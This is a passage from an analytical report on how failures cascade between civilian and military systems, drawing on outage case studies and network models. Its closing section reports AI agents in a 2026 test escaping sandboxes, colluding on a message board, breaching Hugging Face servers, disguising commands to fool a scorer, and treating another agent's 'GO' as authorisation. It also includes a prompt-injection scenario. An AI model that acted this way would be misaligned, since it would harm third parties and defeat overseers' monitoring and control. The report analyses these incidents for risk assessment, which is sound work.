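The best official account of a single fault affecting both military and civilian users comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch armed forces run a fibre-optic network called NAFIN, which also serves other parts of the government. On the evening of 27 August 2024, a software error stopped it from routing data. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025), a letter from the state secretary for defence, traces the failure to a fault in time synchronisation.

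The armed forces' office network had serious problems, as did the military police, the coastguard, Eindhoven Airport and communications in emergency control rooms. Government offices in The Hague lost services the next morning. The website of the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer) also lists municipalities and DigiD, the login that residents use for government services, as affected.

Engineers fixed the cause within 13 hours, against a target of four. In the letter, the state secretary accepts the findings of two outside reviews that the defence ministry was poorly prepared and had treated the failure mainly as an internal matter, paying too little attention to the civilian organisations on the network. The ministry was also slow to involve senior officials, partly because the fault began outside office hours. It has since printed instructions and bought more equipment that works without the internet.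 As of the letter in March 2025, the civilian users still had no alternative network.

### Cloud services and the CrowdStrike failure

A fault in a cloud service or widely used software can spread further than a fault in a cable, because the users do not have to be near one another. Several parts of the US Department of Defense use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and its office and security products, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD 'monitoring' networks in wake of CrowdStrike outage*. Cloud companies keep separate data centres for government work, which protects the department from a flood or power cut at a commercial site. A bad update can still affect both sites if they run the same software.

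CrowdStrike, a US cybersecurity company, issued such an update on the evening of 18 July 2024, US Pacific time. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows, where it watches for intruders. The Indian Health Service, a US government agency, told its staff that Falcon expected 20 inputs but the update supplied 21. Falcon then tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices.

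CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but by then the machines had crashed, and staff had to repair most of them by hand. In Perrow's terms, this was very tight coupling, because the update reached customers around the world before anyone could intervene. The update was also authentic, so verifying the sender would not have stopped it.

The effect on US defence bodies appears to have been small. On 19 July General Charles Brown, then the country's most senior officer, said that every report he had received showed "no impact on DOD operations". The individual answers to DefenseScoop that day were less complete:

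| Body | What DefenseScoop found |
|---|---|
| US Transportation Command | Reported no issues |
| Pentagon Inspector General | Reported no issues |
| Defense Health Agency | Did not use the software |
| Navy and Marine Corps | Were reporting no interruptions, though the Navy would not discuss its networks officially |
| Army and Air Force | Had not replied |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense and US Cyber Command | Were monitoring, and would not comment on the state of their networks |

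Breaking Defense (2024) notes that CrowdStrike did business with the Pentagon and had advertised the fact. Even so, Gulf News counted the Pentagon among the few federal bodies unharmed by the CrowdStrike update, while the Treasury's payment systems had brief disruptions. There seems to be no public explanation for this. The Pentagon may have used the software on few important machines, or it may have delayed the update.

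All of these statements date from the first day, and a military that had lost something important would have good reason to keep quiet. They are decent evidence that nothing large went wrong, but weak evidence against smaller failures. Brown thought adversaries would see such a failure as a way to "put sand into gears" when the United States was trying to send forces to a crisis. Those forces would partly depend on civilian airlines, which cancelled thousands of flights that week.

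### Blocked roads and ports

A stalled car causes an army convoy serious trouble only if it stops somewhere the convoy must pass, there is no quick way around it, and someone needs the troops or supplies before the road clears.

Roads usually fail the second and third of these tests. A convoy can take another street, drive over the kerb or tow a car out of the way. Large movements also take days or weeks. In the Wuhan robotaxi failure, some passengers waited nearly two hours. If a convoy were delayed that long on its way to a ship that spends two weeks at sea, the delay would probably no longer matter by the time the ship arrived.

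The exceptions involve people who have to move immediately. The crew of an alert aircraft may live outside the base, and a fire engine may have to enter through a single gate. A robotaxi failure that can block an ambulance in San Francisco could also block the crew or the fire engine. If robotaxis stopped all over a city during a crisis, the police might also be too busy to clear a route for the army.

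Ports offer fewer detours. A wartime shipment needs a quay with enough space, enough cranes and deep enough water, and its lorries usually enter through a few gates. A queue of driverless lorries at those gates could delay loading for hours, and a blocked channel would be much worse.

On 26 March 2024, the container ship Dali lost electrical power in Baltimore and hit a bridge, which collapsed, killing six road workers. The wreckage trapped several ships in the harbour, including four from the Ready Reserve Force, a government fleet that carries military equipment in wartime. Salvage crews opened temporary channels within weeks and cleared the main one by 10 June. The US National Transportation Safety Board later traced the loss of power to a loose wire.

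A small civilian fault immobilised military transport, with no message passing between civilian and military systems and no AI involved. There is no public sign that this delayed an operation, and the United States had other ships and ports. But the immobilised ships had no other route, so the case is stronger evidence than any traffic jam that civilian failures can physically affect the military.

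### The 2014 U-2 flight plan

Two well-documented failures spread in the opposite direction, from military or security systems to civilian ones. On 30 April 2014, a US Air Force U-2, a spy plane that flies at about 60,000 feet, was training near Los Angeles. The Air Force had filed the required flight plan, and a civilian air-traffic computer stopped working properly after processing it.

The computer was part of ERAM, the system the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to manage high-altitude traffic. According to CBS News' *FAA says U-2 spy plane data snarled L.A. air traffic*, the plan used visual flight rules, under which pilots are responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. The software detected a conflict between those rules and the altitude, and tried to route the U-2 at 10,000 feet. It then began calculating how to move all the lower traffic out of the way. The FAA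 said this took up much of the available memory and interrupted the computer's other work.

The FAA told the Los Angeles Times (2014) that it had resolved the problem in about an hour. The president of the local controllers' union put it at 46 minutes, according to Scott and Menn (2014). A backup helped controllers guide the planes already in the air, while hundreds of others bound for southern California stayed on the ground. Controllers telephoned neighbouring centres to pass on flight plans. Los Angeles International Airport alone had 27 cancellations, 212 delays and 27 diversions.

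The FAA responded by adding memory and requiring altitude details in every flight plan. These changes fixed the problem this plan had caused, but ERAM remained vulnerable to other failures. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2018) counted seven ERAM failures since 2014. In August 2015, a tool on controllers' workstations overloaded the system's memory, affecting thousands of flights over several days.

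The link between the Air Force and the FAA was deliberate, since military and civilian aircraft share the sky. ERAM was designed to receive and read Air Force flight plans. The harm spread through a close, planned connection, which fits the view that near-term risk stays among systems that communicate closely. Unexpectedly, one odd plan could interfere with every other flight because ERAM's software functions shared a memory. Perrow would call that a complex interaction. The backup and the telephones gave people enough slack to keep the planes apart.

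### False collision alerts near Washington in 2025

In the first week of March 2025, pilots near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received warnings from the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) about aircraft that were not there. TCAS exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend if one comes too close. Pilots train to obey at once, so they treat this data feed almost as a command, even when an alert is false.

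Two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives described the FAA's findings in a 2025 letter. Pilots received ten false instructions to avoid a collision, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the false instructions to counter-drone equipment that the U.S. Secret Service had switched on at a nearby Department of Defense site. The FAA had approved the equipment for a particular frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring frequencies. According to the letter, the Secret Service operated it outside those limits and did not notify the FAA.

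Fortune (2025) reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee overseeing aviation, said the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing the technology on 1 March despite an FAA warning. The Secret Service denied testing anything that day, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The FAA's account is more convincing because it rests on a measurement of the signals, though the letter still describes the breach of the rules as alleged. There seems to be no official figure for how long the equipment transmitted.

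In February 2026 the FAA briefly closed El Paso airport to all traffic. The agency was worried about tests of an anti-drone laser at Fort Bliss, a nearby Army base, according to unnamed sources cited in *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026). Here people stopped the flights as a precaution, before any equipment had misled a pilot.

In the Washington alerts, the counter-drone equipment and the airliners were tightly coupled only because they were close together and used similar frequencies. No exchange of messages between them was planned, so a diagram of data links would not have shown the coupling. The alerts are an exception to the idea that problems spread only between systems that communicate.

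### Why the reverse direction needs its own evidence

The U-2 case, in which a spy plane stopped civilian flights, is not evidence that a civilian plane could stop an air-defence system. ERAM has to accept flight plans from thousands of aircraft and had no good way to handle an unusual one. A military computer may accept fewer inputs, pass them through a guard and have different memory limits. It may also have the same sort of bug, but nobody could tell that from the failure in Los Angeles.

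Radio interference is different because it can work in both directions. A civilian transmitter on the wrong frequency can disturb a military receiver as easily as a military transmitter can disturb an airliner. Whether it would disturb an important receiver depends on distance, power, filters and how well the military equipment resists jamming, which its designers expect from an enemy. The Washington alerts therefore make civilian interference with military equipment more plausible, but they don't show how much harm it would cause.

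The public record also captures civilian disruptions better than military ones. When flights stop, thousands of passengers notice, and the FAA has to explain why. When a military network slows down, its operators may never say so, as the answers about CrowdStrike showed. A larger number of public cases in one direction is therefore weak evidence that most failures go in that direction. The ships trapped in Baltimore and the bases that lost power in Texas are better evidence of failures reaching the military than either aviation case.

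### RAND's view of the nuclear risk

The worst outcome of any of these routes would be a nuclear war started by mistake. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND, rates an AI directly causing a nuclear detonation as the least likely of its nuclear scenarios, and an AI giving false input to human decision-makers as more likely. It also finds the evidence inadequate to show that AI would cause a catastrophe within the period it covers.

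The ranking fits the history fairly well. In the alarms of 1979 and 1995, people received false or misunderstood information, but no weapon received an order. The ranking shows only relative likelihood, so even a scenario ranked above the least likely one may be very unlikely. Inadequate evidence doesn't establish either safety or danger, so the question remains open.

A later RAND report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable, human extinction would not be a plausible outcome in any of the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Faulty traffic software has no intentions, so on RAND's reasoning it would not plausibly cause human extinction. A false warning that started a limited nuclear war could still kill millions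 of people.

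## How failures spread between connected networks

One civilian failure can cause many others before any of them affects the armed forces. The risk to the military therefore depends both on how far failures spread among civilian systems and on how closely those systems are connected to military ones. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine.

### A branching model with two domains

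Suppose that, on average, each civilian failure causes Rc more civilian failures and e military ones, while each military failure causes Rm more military failures and no civilian ones. For example, a dead traffic signal might jam nearby junctions, those jams might cause others, and very occasionally one might stop a fire engine from reaching a military base.

If Rc is 0.8, the first failure causes an average of 0.8 more, those cause 0.64 more, and so on. The total, including the first, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5. Each of the five causes an average of e military failures, which then multiply in the same way inside the military. The expected number of military failures from one civilian failure is therefore:

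e / ((1 − Rc)(1 − Rm))

With e = 0.001, Rc = 0.8 and Rm = 0.3, this is about 0.007, or seven military failures for every 1,000 original civilian ones. If Rc rises to 0.98 and nothing else changes, it is about 0.07, because the average cascade now contains 50 civilian failures instead of five, and each could spread to the military network. Tight coupling among civilian systems can therefore endanger a military base that has hardly any connection to them.

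Reducing Rc from 0.98 to 0.96 would halve the expected military failures, and so would halving e. Making the city's traffic jams slightly less likely to spread could therefore protect the base as much as removing half of the base's links to the city.

These figures are average numbers of military failures per cascade, not probabilities. An average of 0.07 could mean that seven cascades in 100 each cause one military failure, or that seven in 1,000 each cause ten at once. The second case would be much harder to manage, because the armed forces might not have enough spare equipment for all ten failures.

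The formula stops working when Rc or Rm reaches 1. At Rc = 1 each failure causes one more on average, and the formula divides by zero. At Rc = 1.2 it gives a negative number of military failures, which is meaningless. A real cascade would eventually end because nothing was left to fail or because someone stopped it, but the model includes neither limit.

The model is a small version of a multi-type branching process, which *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) applied to blackouts. The paper arranges the averages in a matrix, a table with one row for each type of failure. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is the factor by which a long cascade grows or shrinks each round, and the cascade is certain to die out if this factor is 1 or less. When military failures cannot cause civilian ones, the eigenvalues are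 Rc and Rm.

Failures can also spread from military to civilian systems, as happened with the U-2 flight plan. If each military failure caused an average of d civilian ones, the denominator would become (1 − Rc)(1 − Rm) − ed. With Rc at 0.98 and d at 0.5, the result rises only from 0.071 to 0.074, because so few failures reach military systems.

Qi and colleagues tested their method on simulated blackouts in a standard test grid. Counting failed lines, lost supply and isolated parts of the grid together put the grid closer to the critical value of 1 than counting them separately did. They think the method could also work between power and transport systems, but did not test that. There seems to be no public estimate of e for a city and a military base.

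Rc can also rise slowly without anyone noticing. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* proposes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which small disruptions weaken society's systems over time until a modest shock causes a collapse. In the branching model, raising Rc from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average cascade from five failures to ten, and raising it to 0.95 doubles the average again to 20. A city that cut its spare staff and equipment a little each year might see only slightly longer disruptions at first. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not measure how close any real system is to collapse.

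### Two networks that depend on each other

The branching model doesn't map a network's connections, so it can't show which failures cut off parts that still work. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) presents a better-known model that can. The 2003 blackout in Italy prompted that model, according to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017).

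The model has two networks, such as a power grid and a communications network. Each consists of nodes (power stations in one, computers in the other) with random links between them. Every node also depends on a partner in the other network, since computers need electricity and power stations need computers to control them. A cascade then works like this:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their partner computers fail with them.
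2. The lost links leave some working nodes cut off from the largest connected group. The model assumes that these nodes stop working too.
3. Their partners in the other network fail, which cuts off more nodes there.
4. The process repeats until no more nodes fail.

The result depends on k, the average number of links per node. A single random network falls apart when the share of nodes that survive the initial failures drops to 1/k. For two fully dependent networks, the threshold is 2.4554/k. With four links per node, these thresholds are 25 per cent and about 61 per cent. A single network can therefore lose nearly three-quarters of its nodes and keep a large connected group, while the pair collapses after an initial loss of about 39 per cent.

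The pair also collapses more suddenly. In a single network, the connected group shrinks steadily to nothing as the initial damage increases. In the pair, about 31 per cent of the nodes still work together just before the collapse, and slightly more initial damage leaves almost none.

Hubs, which are nodes with many links, usually help a single network survive random failures because they hold so much of it together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub can fail because it relies on a node in the other network that has few links and is easily cut off. This explains why Buldyrev and colleagues found that paired networks were more vulnerable when the number of links varied more from node to node, the reverse of the usual result for single networks.

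Full dependence is an extreme assumption, since many computers have batteries and some power stations can run without the internet. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models networks in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. The networks still collapsed suddenly when dependence was strong, but declined gradually when it was weak. Failures passed back and forth between the networks in both cases.

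Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give a formula for the point where one kind of failure changes to the other, assuming that both random networks suffer the same initial damage:

q = 1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1) / k

The share of nodes that depend on the other network is called q. With four links per node, the threshold is q = 0.5, so the networks decline gradually if no more than half of their nodes are dependent.

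Power lines and roads mostly connect places that are near each other, so Bashan and colleagues also modelled networks as square grids. Their main result was that any dependence between these grids made the collapse sudden. But they chose each node's partner in the other grid at random, regardless of distance. A traffic light usually gets its power from a nearby line, so the result may overstate the danger to a real city.

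Military and civilian networks also depend on each other unequally. A base may need power from the local grid, which can usually run without the base. Suppose 10 per cent of military nodes depend on civilian ones, no civilian node depends on the military, and both networks have four links per node. If 30 per cent of the civilian nodes fail, the equations of Parshani and colleagues predict that about 94 per cent of the military network will stay connected, down from 98 per cent before the failure. If every node in each network depended on a node in the other, the same failure would leave only about 56 per cent of each network working. One-way dependence is safer because failures in the military network cannot spread back to the civilian one.

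### Models that follow the flow of power

In the models of Buldyrev and others, damage within a network depends only on which nodes are still connected. In a power grid, it also depends on how electricity flows. When a power line fails, its electricity automatically moves to every other available path, which can overload a line hundreds of miles away while the lines next to the failure are fine.

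Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well a map of a power grid's links predicts the size of blackouts. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the number of generators each place could still reach with the size of the blackout in a model of electricity flow. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the correlation was 0.477 over all the simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many failures that barely affected the connections caused very large blackouts, so a map of links can make a grid look safer than it is, as well as more dangerous.

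Modelling the flow through two connected networks can even reverse the conclusion. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) connected varying shares of a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communications network, then made 5 per cent of the nodes fail at random. A simulated control centre used the communications network to find overloaded lines and reduce supply or demand before more of them failed.

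More connections made this grid more robust, even when a local power cut could disable the communications equipment. Adding connections did harm only in a version where losing a communications node immediately shut down the power equipment at the same place. Korkali and colleagues consider that version unrealistic because engineers try to avoid such designs. They recommend keeping the useful link and adding backup power, such as batteries in traffic signals on important roads. Those batteries might have prevented some of the trouble at San Francisco's dark junctions.

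This is a strong argument against the idea that connections are always dangerous, but the simulation leaves out failures that matter for AI. Messages from the grid could fail to arrive, but those that did arrive were true, and the control centre responded to them as well as it could. A faulty AI might send wrong readings or choose a bad response. The Patriot batteries that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 had working links and still shared a mistake.

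Traffic and military orders would need their own models. When a road closes, some drivers will stay home, while others take different routes and may cause a jam several miles away. A mistaken order can go to 100 units as easily as to one, so it can spread very fast, but an officer in any of those units may question it. No public model seems to combine these details for a city and the forces stationed near it.

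### The 2010 Flash Crash

A fast cascade among automated systems has already happened in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the fall largely to a big automated order to sell stock-index futures, which are contracts whose price follows an index of share prices.

The selling program set its speed by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. Eckersley (2018), in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, the EFF paper on military AI, also blames an individual trader whose manual orders interacted with the much larger automated market.

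At about 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned and the futures began to recover. But the pause did not cover individual shares, which trade on other exchanges. Many of them kept falling for several minutes, and some sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at the most extreme prices.

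The pause could work because one exchange controlled all trading in those contracts and a five-second delay did little harm. It was less effective against trouble that had already spread to another market. A city would face the same problem if it stopped its robotaxis after they had blocked the road to a base.

Eckersley adds that people can generally recover from cascades in finance and communications. In 2016, for example, the Mirai malware took over home routers and video recorders and used them to overwhelm Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites. PayPal, the BBC and many others had outages that lasted roughly two hours. An exchange can cancel a trade, whereas a missile strike on an airliner is irreversible. He thinks the greatest danger of military AI is that opposing forces' automated systems could react to each other in ways nobody had modelled, and start or escalate a war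 by accident.

Eckersley does not estimate how likely this is, and his examples come from finance and the internet. The comparison is still reasonable, because rival armed forces have even less reason than rival traders to tell each other how their systems will react. His argument also concerns military systems on both sides, so a civilian failure could at most supply the false signal that starts the exchange.

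### AI as a hidden link

AI can also connect systems that look separate on a map of cables and power lines. In *SoK*, a review of research on general-purpose AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) point out that failures can spread through shared software, models and data. Two power companies on different continents might make the same mistake because they use the same AI model.

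Thapa and colleagues' main example is an electricity company whose staff use an AI assistant to investigate faults. An attacker alters a document that the assistant reads, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe change to the grid. A tired operator accepts it because it resembles normal procedure. The change puts more strain on neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the false information, which delays the repair. The scenario is invented, but each step is plausible, and an accidental error in the document could start the same chain of events.

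In the branching model, a shared AI product could raise Rc and e together. If a base and the local electricity company both relied on the same assistant, an error in the assistant could reach the base without a power cut. The assumption that each failure spreads independently would then be wrong, and the formula could badly underestimate the number of military failures.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", which means limiting what an AI system can connect to, what it can change and how much damage it can do. The operator should be able to reverse its actions, and a person should approve the serious ones. These measures would help against accidents as well as attacks. The review draws on a wide range of literature, but it does not test whether bounded deployment would stop a real cascade.

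### Brakes between civilian and military systems

The Flash Crash is a reason to look for similar brakes between civilian and military systems. The simplest is a pause, but its value depends on when it comes. With Rc at 0.98, the first ten rounds of civilian failures, counting the original one, contain only about nine of the eventual 50 failures, so stopping the cascade there would prevent most of the damage. With Rc at 0.8, ten rounds contain about 4.5 of the eventual five, so the same pause would prevent very little.

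*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* also recommends acting early, and compares AI failures to a pandemic. In a pandemic, closing borders helps most before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The paper adds that manual checks may be too slow for widely used AI systems, so automatic oversight may be necessary despite its risks.

Pauses also have drawbacks. An air-defence crew can't stop for five seconds if a real missile is about to arrive. People may also act sooner if they expect a pause. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. The rule ended trading early twice in four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and regulators suspended it. A commander who expected a pause to disable his launchers might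 similarly fire before it began.

Two hostile armies also have no shared authority like an exchange. The nearest equivalent is an agreement between them. Eckersley wants armed forces to study how their systems might provoke each other and agree on limits in advance. He also recommends keeping AI out of targeting and firing decisions and using it for work such as logistics and repairs. This would reduce the worst outcomes, but military logistics systems also have the most links to civilian ones.

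A rate limit slows a cascade by restricting how much can change at once. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed about 8.5 million devices in 2024. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of them first and waited for problems to appear, the number would have been about 85,000. A robotaxi company could update its fleet in the same way, and an army could install new software on one battery before the others. But the remaining machines would then have to wait for urgent fixes, including those for security flaws that attackers already know about.

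A fallback mode lets a system keep working, usually with less capacity, after it loses something it needs. Generators keep bases running this way, and telephones did the same for air traffic controllers in Los Angeles. In the branching model, a good fallback reduces e because fewer civilian failures become military ones. A bad fallback can do the opposite, as apparently happened when more than 100 robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan. Engineers should therefore test a fallback with everyone using it at once.

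Using different suppliers can prevent one fault from reaching everybody. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, worry that armed forces will all choose whichever AI model performs best at a task, which would create a single point of failure. They recommend building several different models for the same job. Buying from two companies may not be enough, though, because one attack can work on several models with similar designs (*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*). Extra models also give the armed forces more software to maintain and check.

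Of these measures, backup power and gradual updates seem the easiest to justify. They don't require agreement between rival countries, and they help against ordinary faults and storms even if a failure never spreads from traffic signals to military systems.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

Perrow would doubt that brakes are enough, because safety devices can make a system more complex. The NORAD alarms of 1980 support his point, because they came from test messages meant to show that the warning lines worked. Feldman and colleagues apply his idea of normal accidents to AI weapons, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. They expect military pressure for speed to gradually remove people from decisions.

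Much of the evidence for the rival school, high reliability theory, comes from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studied air traffic control, nuclear power and US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s. On a carrier, aircraft land about a minute apart on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The researchers found that crews trained constantly and checked each other's work, and that even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations if something looked wrong. At busy moments, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank.

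The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the good safety record to support the high-reliability view, but he found many near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence. The figure was a bear, but the sabotage alarm spread to other bases. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in fighters with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

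Both sides can cite this case as evidence. The alarm spread through a fault nobody had foreseen, as Perrow would predict, and an alert person stopped it, as the Berkeley researchers would hope. The absence of a nuclear accident cannot settle the argument either, because a theory that accidents are unavoidable in the long run doesn't predict when one will happen.

The high-reliability case is weaker for a cascade from civilian to military systems because the cascade would cross several organisations. An aircraft carrier's crew belongs to one organisation and trains together under one captain, but a city's traffic department, a robotaxi company and an air base have different managers and may never have practised an emergency together. Organisations communicated poorly with each other during both the San Francisco power failure and the Dutch network failure.

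Perrow's argument also has a weakness here, because it applies to tightly coupled systems, and most links between a city's roads and a military base leave hours to respond. His pessimism fits best when there is little time, such as when an air-defence crew has a minute to judge a false report. Joint exercises between cities, companies and bases would help with the slower failures, but the air-defence crew needs its checks in place before the report arrives.

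## AI agents that can move between systems

Most of the failures described so far spread along links that people had built, or through power lines, roads and radio. A general-purpose agent can also look for links itself. In 2026, agents under test broke into outside organisations, although nobody had told them to. There seems to be no public case of an agent reaching a military command system. In the closest reported case, a contractor allegedly gave an agent a working login to the Pentagon's unclassified network.

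### How an agent differs from a signal program

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a goal and a description of its tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The model then writes its next request. A traffic-signal program also works in a loop, but it picks from a short list of phases, while an agent can write any request its tools accept.

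This affects nearly every condition for a harmful command:

| Condition | Signal program | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | Bad signal timings | Any text, including an order to an unrelated system |
| Route | Links that engineers installed | Those links, and any others it finds from the computers it can use |
| Format | Fixed | Can learn a new one from a manual or an error message |
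| Authority | Its own junctions | Any account people give it, and any password it finds |
| Checks | A separate monitor in the signal cabinet | Software limits, and people who may have thousands of actions to review |
| Damage | Jams and crashes | Depends on what it reaches |

Suppose a city asks an agent to find out why its buses are late. The agent could read the manual for the signal controllers, work out how to request their logs and discover that the controllers are rejecting the buses' priority requests. No signal program could do that. But if the agent's account also has permission to change the signal timings, it could use the same skills to change them, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

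The format condition offers the least protection against an agent. Other barriers are stronger because an agent can't forge a digital signature without the secret key or send a message to a network that isn't connected to its own.

An agent can also try many times. If, for illustration, each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). The attempts are independent only if the barrier has many possible weak points. If no cable connects the systems, every attempt fails for the same reason. Agents are therefore a greater threat to barriers that depend on nobody finding a mistake, such as a password left on a public web page, than to physical separation.

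### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have internet access or contact with the other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before.

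From 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks left messages for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages. They also exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

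The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had already obtained their hidden codes by a shortcut, but in their written reasoning they assumed the scoring program would check how they had done it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by continuing. No human attacker directed them. Like the Airbus software at Warsaw, they did harm while pursuing an objective people had given them, but the Airbus software could control only its own aircraft.

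People had several chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised against stopping it as unnecessary. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion there had ended. In Perrow's terms there was plenty of slack, but those in charge of the response did not recognise what the early warnings meant.

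Records of an agent's actions can also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others. All the examples were small, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Still, someone who reviewed only those transcripts would have had the same problem as the Patriot crews in 2003.

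OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure what the models could do. It later estimated that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days there and did not check the company's report.

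Even so, the case is strong evidence that an AI can act through outputs its builders didn't intend. OpenAI gave the agents a source of software packages, and they used it to post messages and to get out to the internet. But they still needed a connection to reach Hugging Face's servers. The package service had internet access, and the servers were online.

### How one agent's message becomes another's instruction

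The weakness behind prompt injection also affects messages between agents, since a language model may treat another agent's suggestion as an order. During the July breach, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. According to OpenAI, another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent described this as authorisation in its reasoning and went ahead.

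The agent that posted "GO" had no authority over Hugging Face or the other agent. Verifying its identity would not have helped, because the missing check was whether it was authorised. The word was only data, but the receiving agent treated it as a command. Unlike ordinary equipment, an agent may treat the same message as information on one occasion and as an order on the next.

Instructions also passed through several agents. Wijk and colleagues describe a coordinating agent that sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while the coordinator was active. The agents that received them often gave parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to the coordinator. Some agents recruited others, pressing them to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. Of the 533 agents active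 on the board as the attack grew, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical in their reasoning and refused to take part. In another case, an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and another agent rejected the idea on the board because the owner was a real person outside the test. Messages from other agents can therefore restrain an agent as well as encourage it, but neither effect is dependable. OpenAI says it is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

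A similar exchange could happen between a city and a robotaxi company. Suppose the city's agent writes "Clear Harbour Road immediately" to the company's agent, intending it as a request. If the company's agent can only draft a notice for a human dispatcher, the dispatcher can ask why, but if it can use the dispatcher's account, it might send 200 cars into the next street and block the gate of a military base. Ordinary software could prevent this by checking whether the sender may request that action before the agent's order goes out. Training the agent to be suspicious would also help, but it is a weaker safeguard because it may not work every time.

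### Government websites

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious incident OpenAI had found, but not the first. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission and got around its access limits. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* attributes this account to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and adds that OpenAI did not notify the Australian authorities until 10 September. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records.

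In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including a simple hacking attempt that failed. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and harassment in four states, taken from a public test of web research. The agents were apparently looking for a statistic and had not been told to hack anything.

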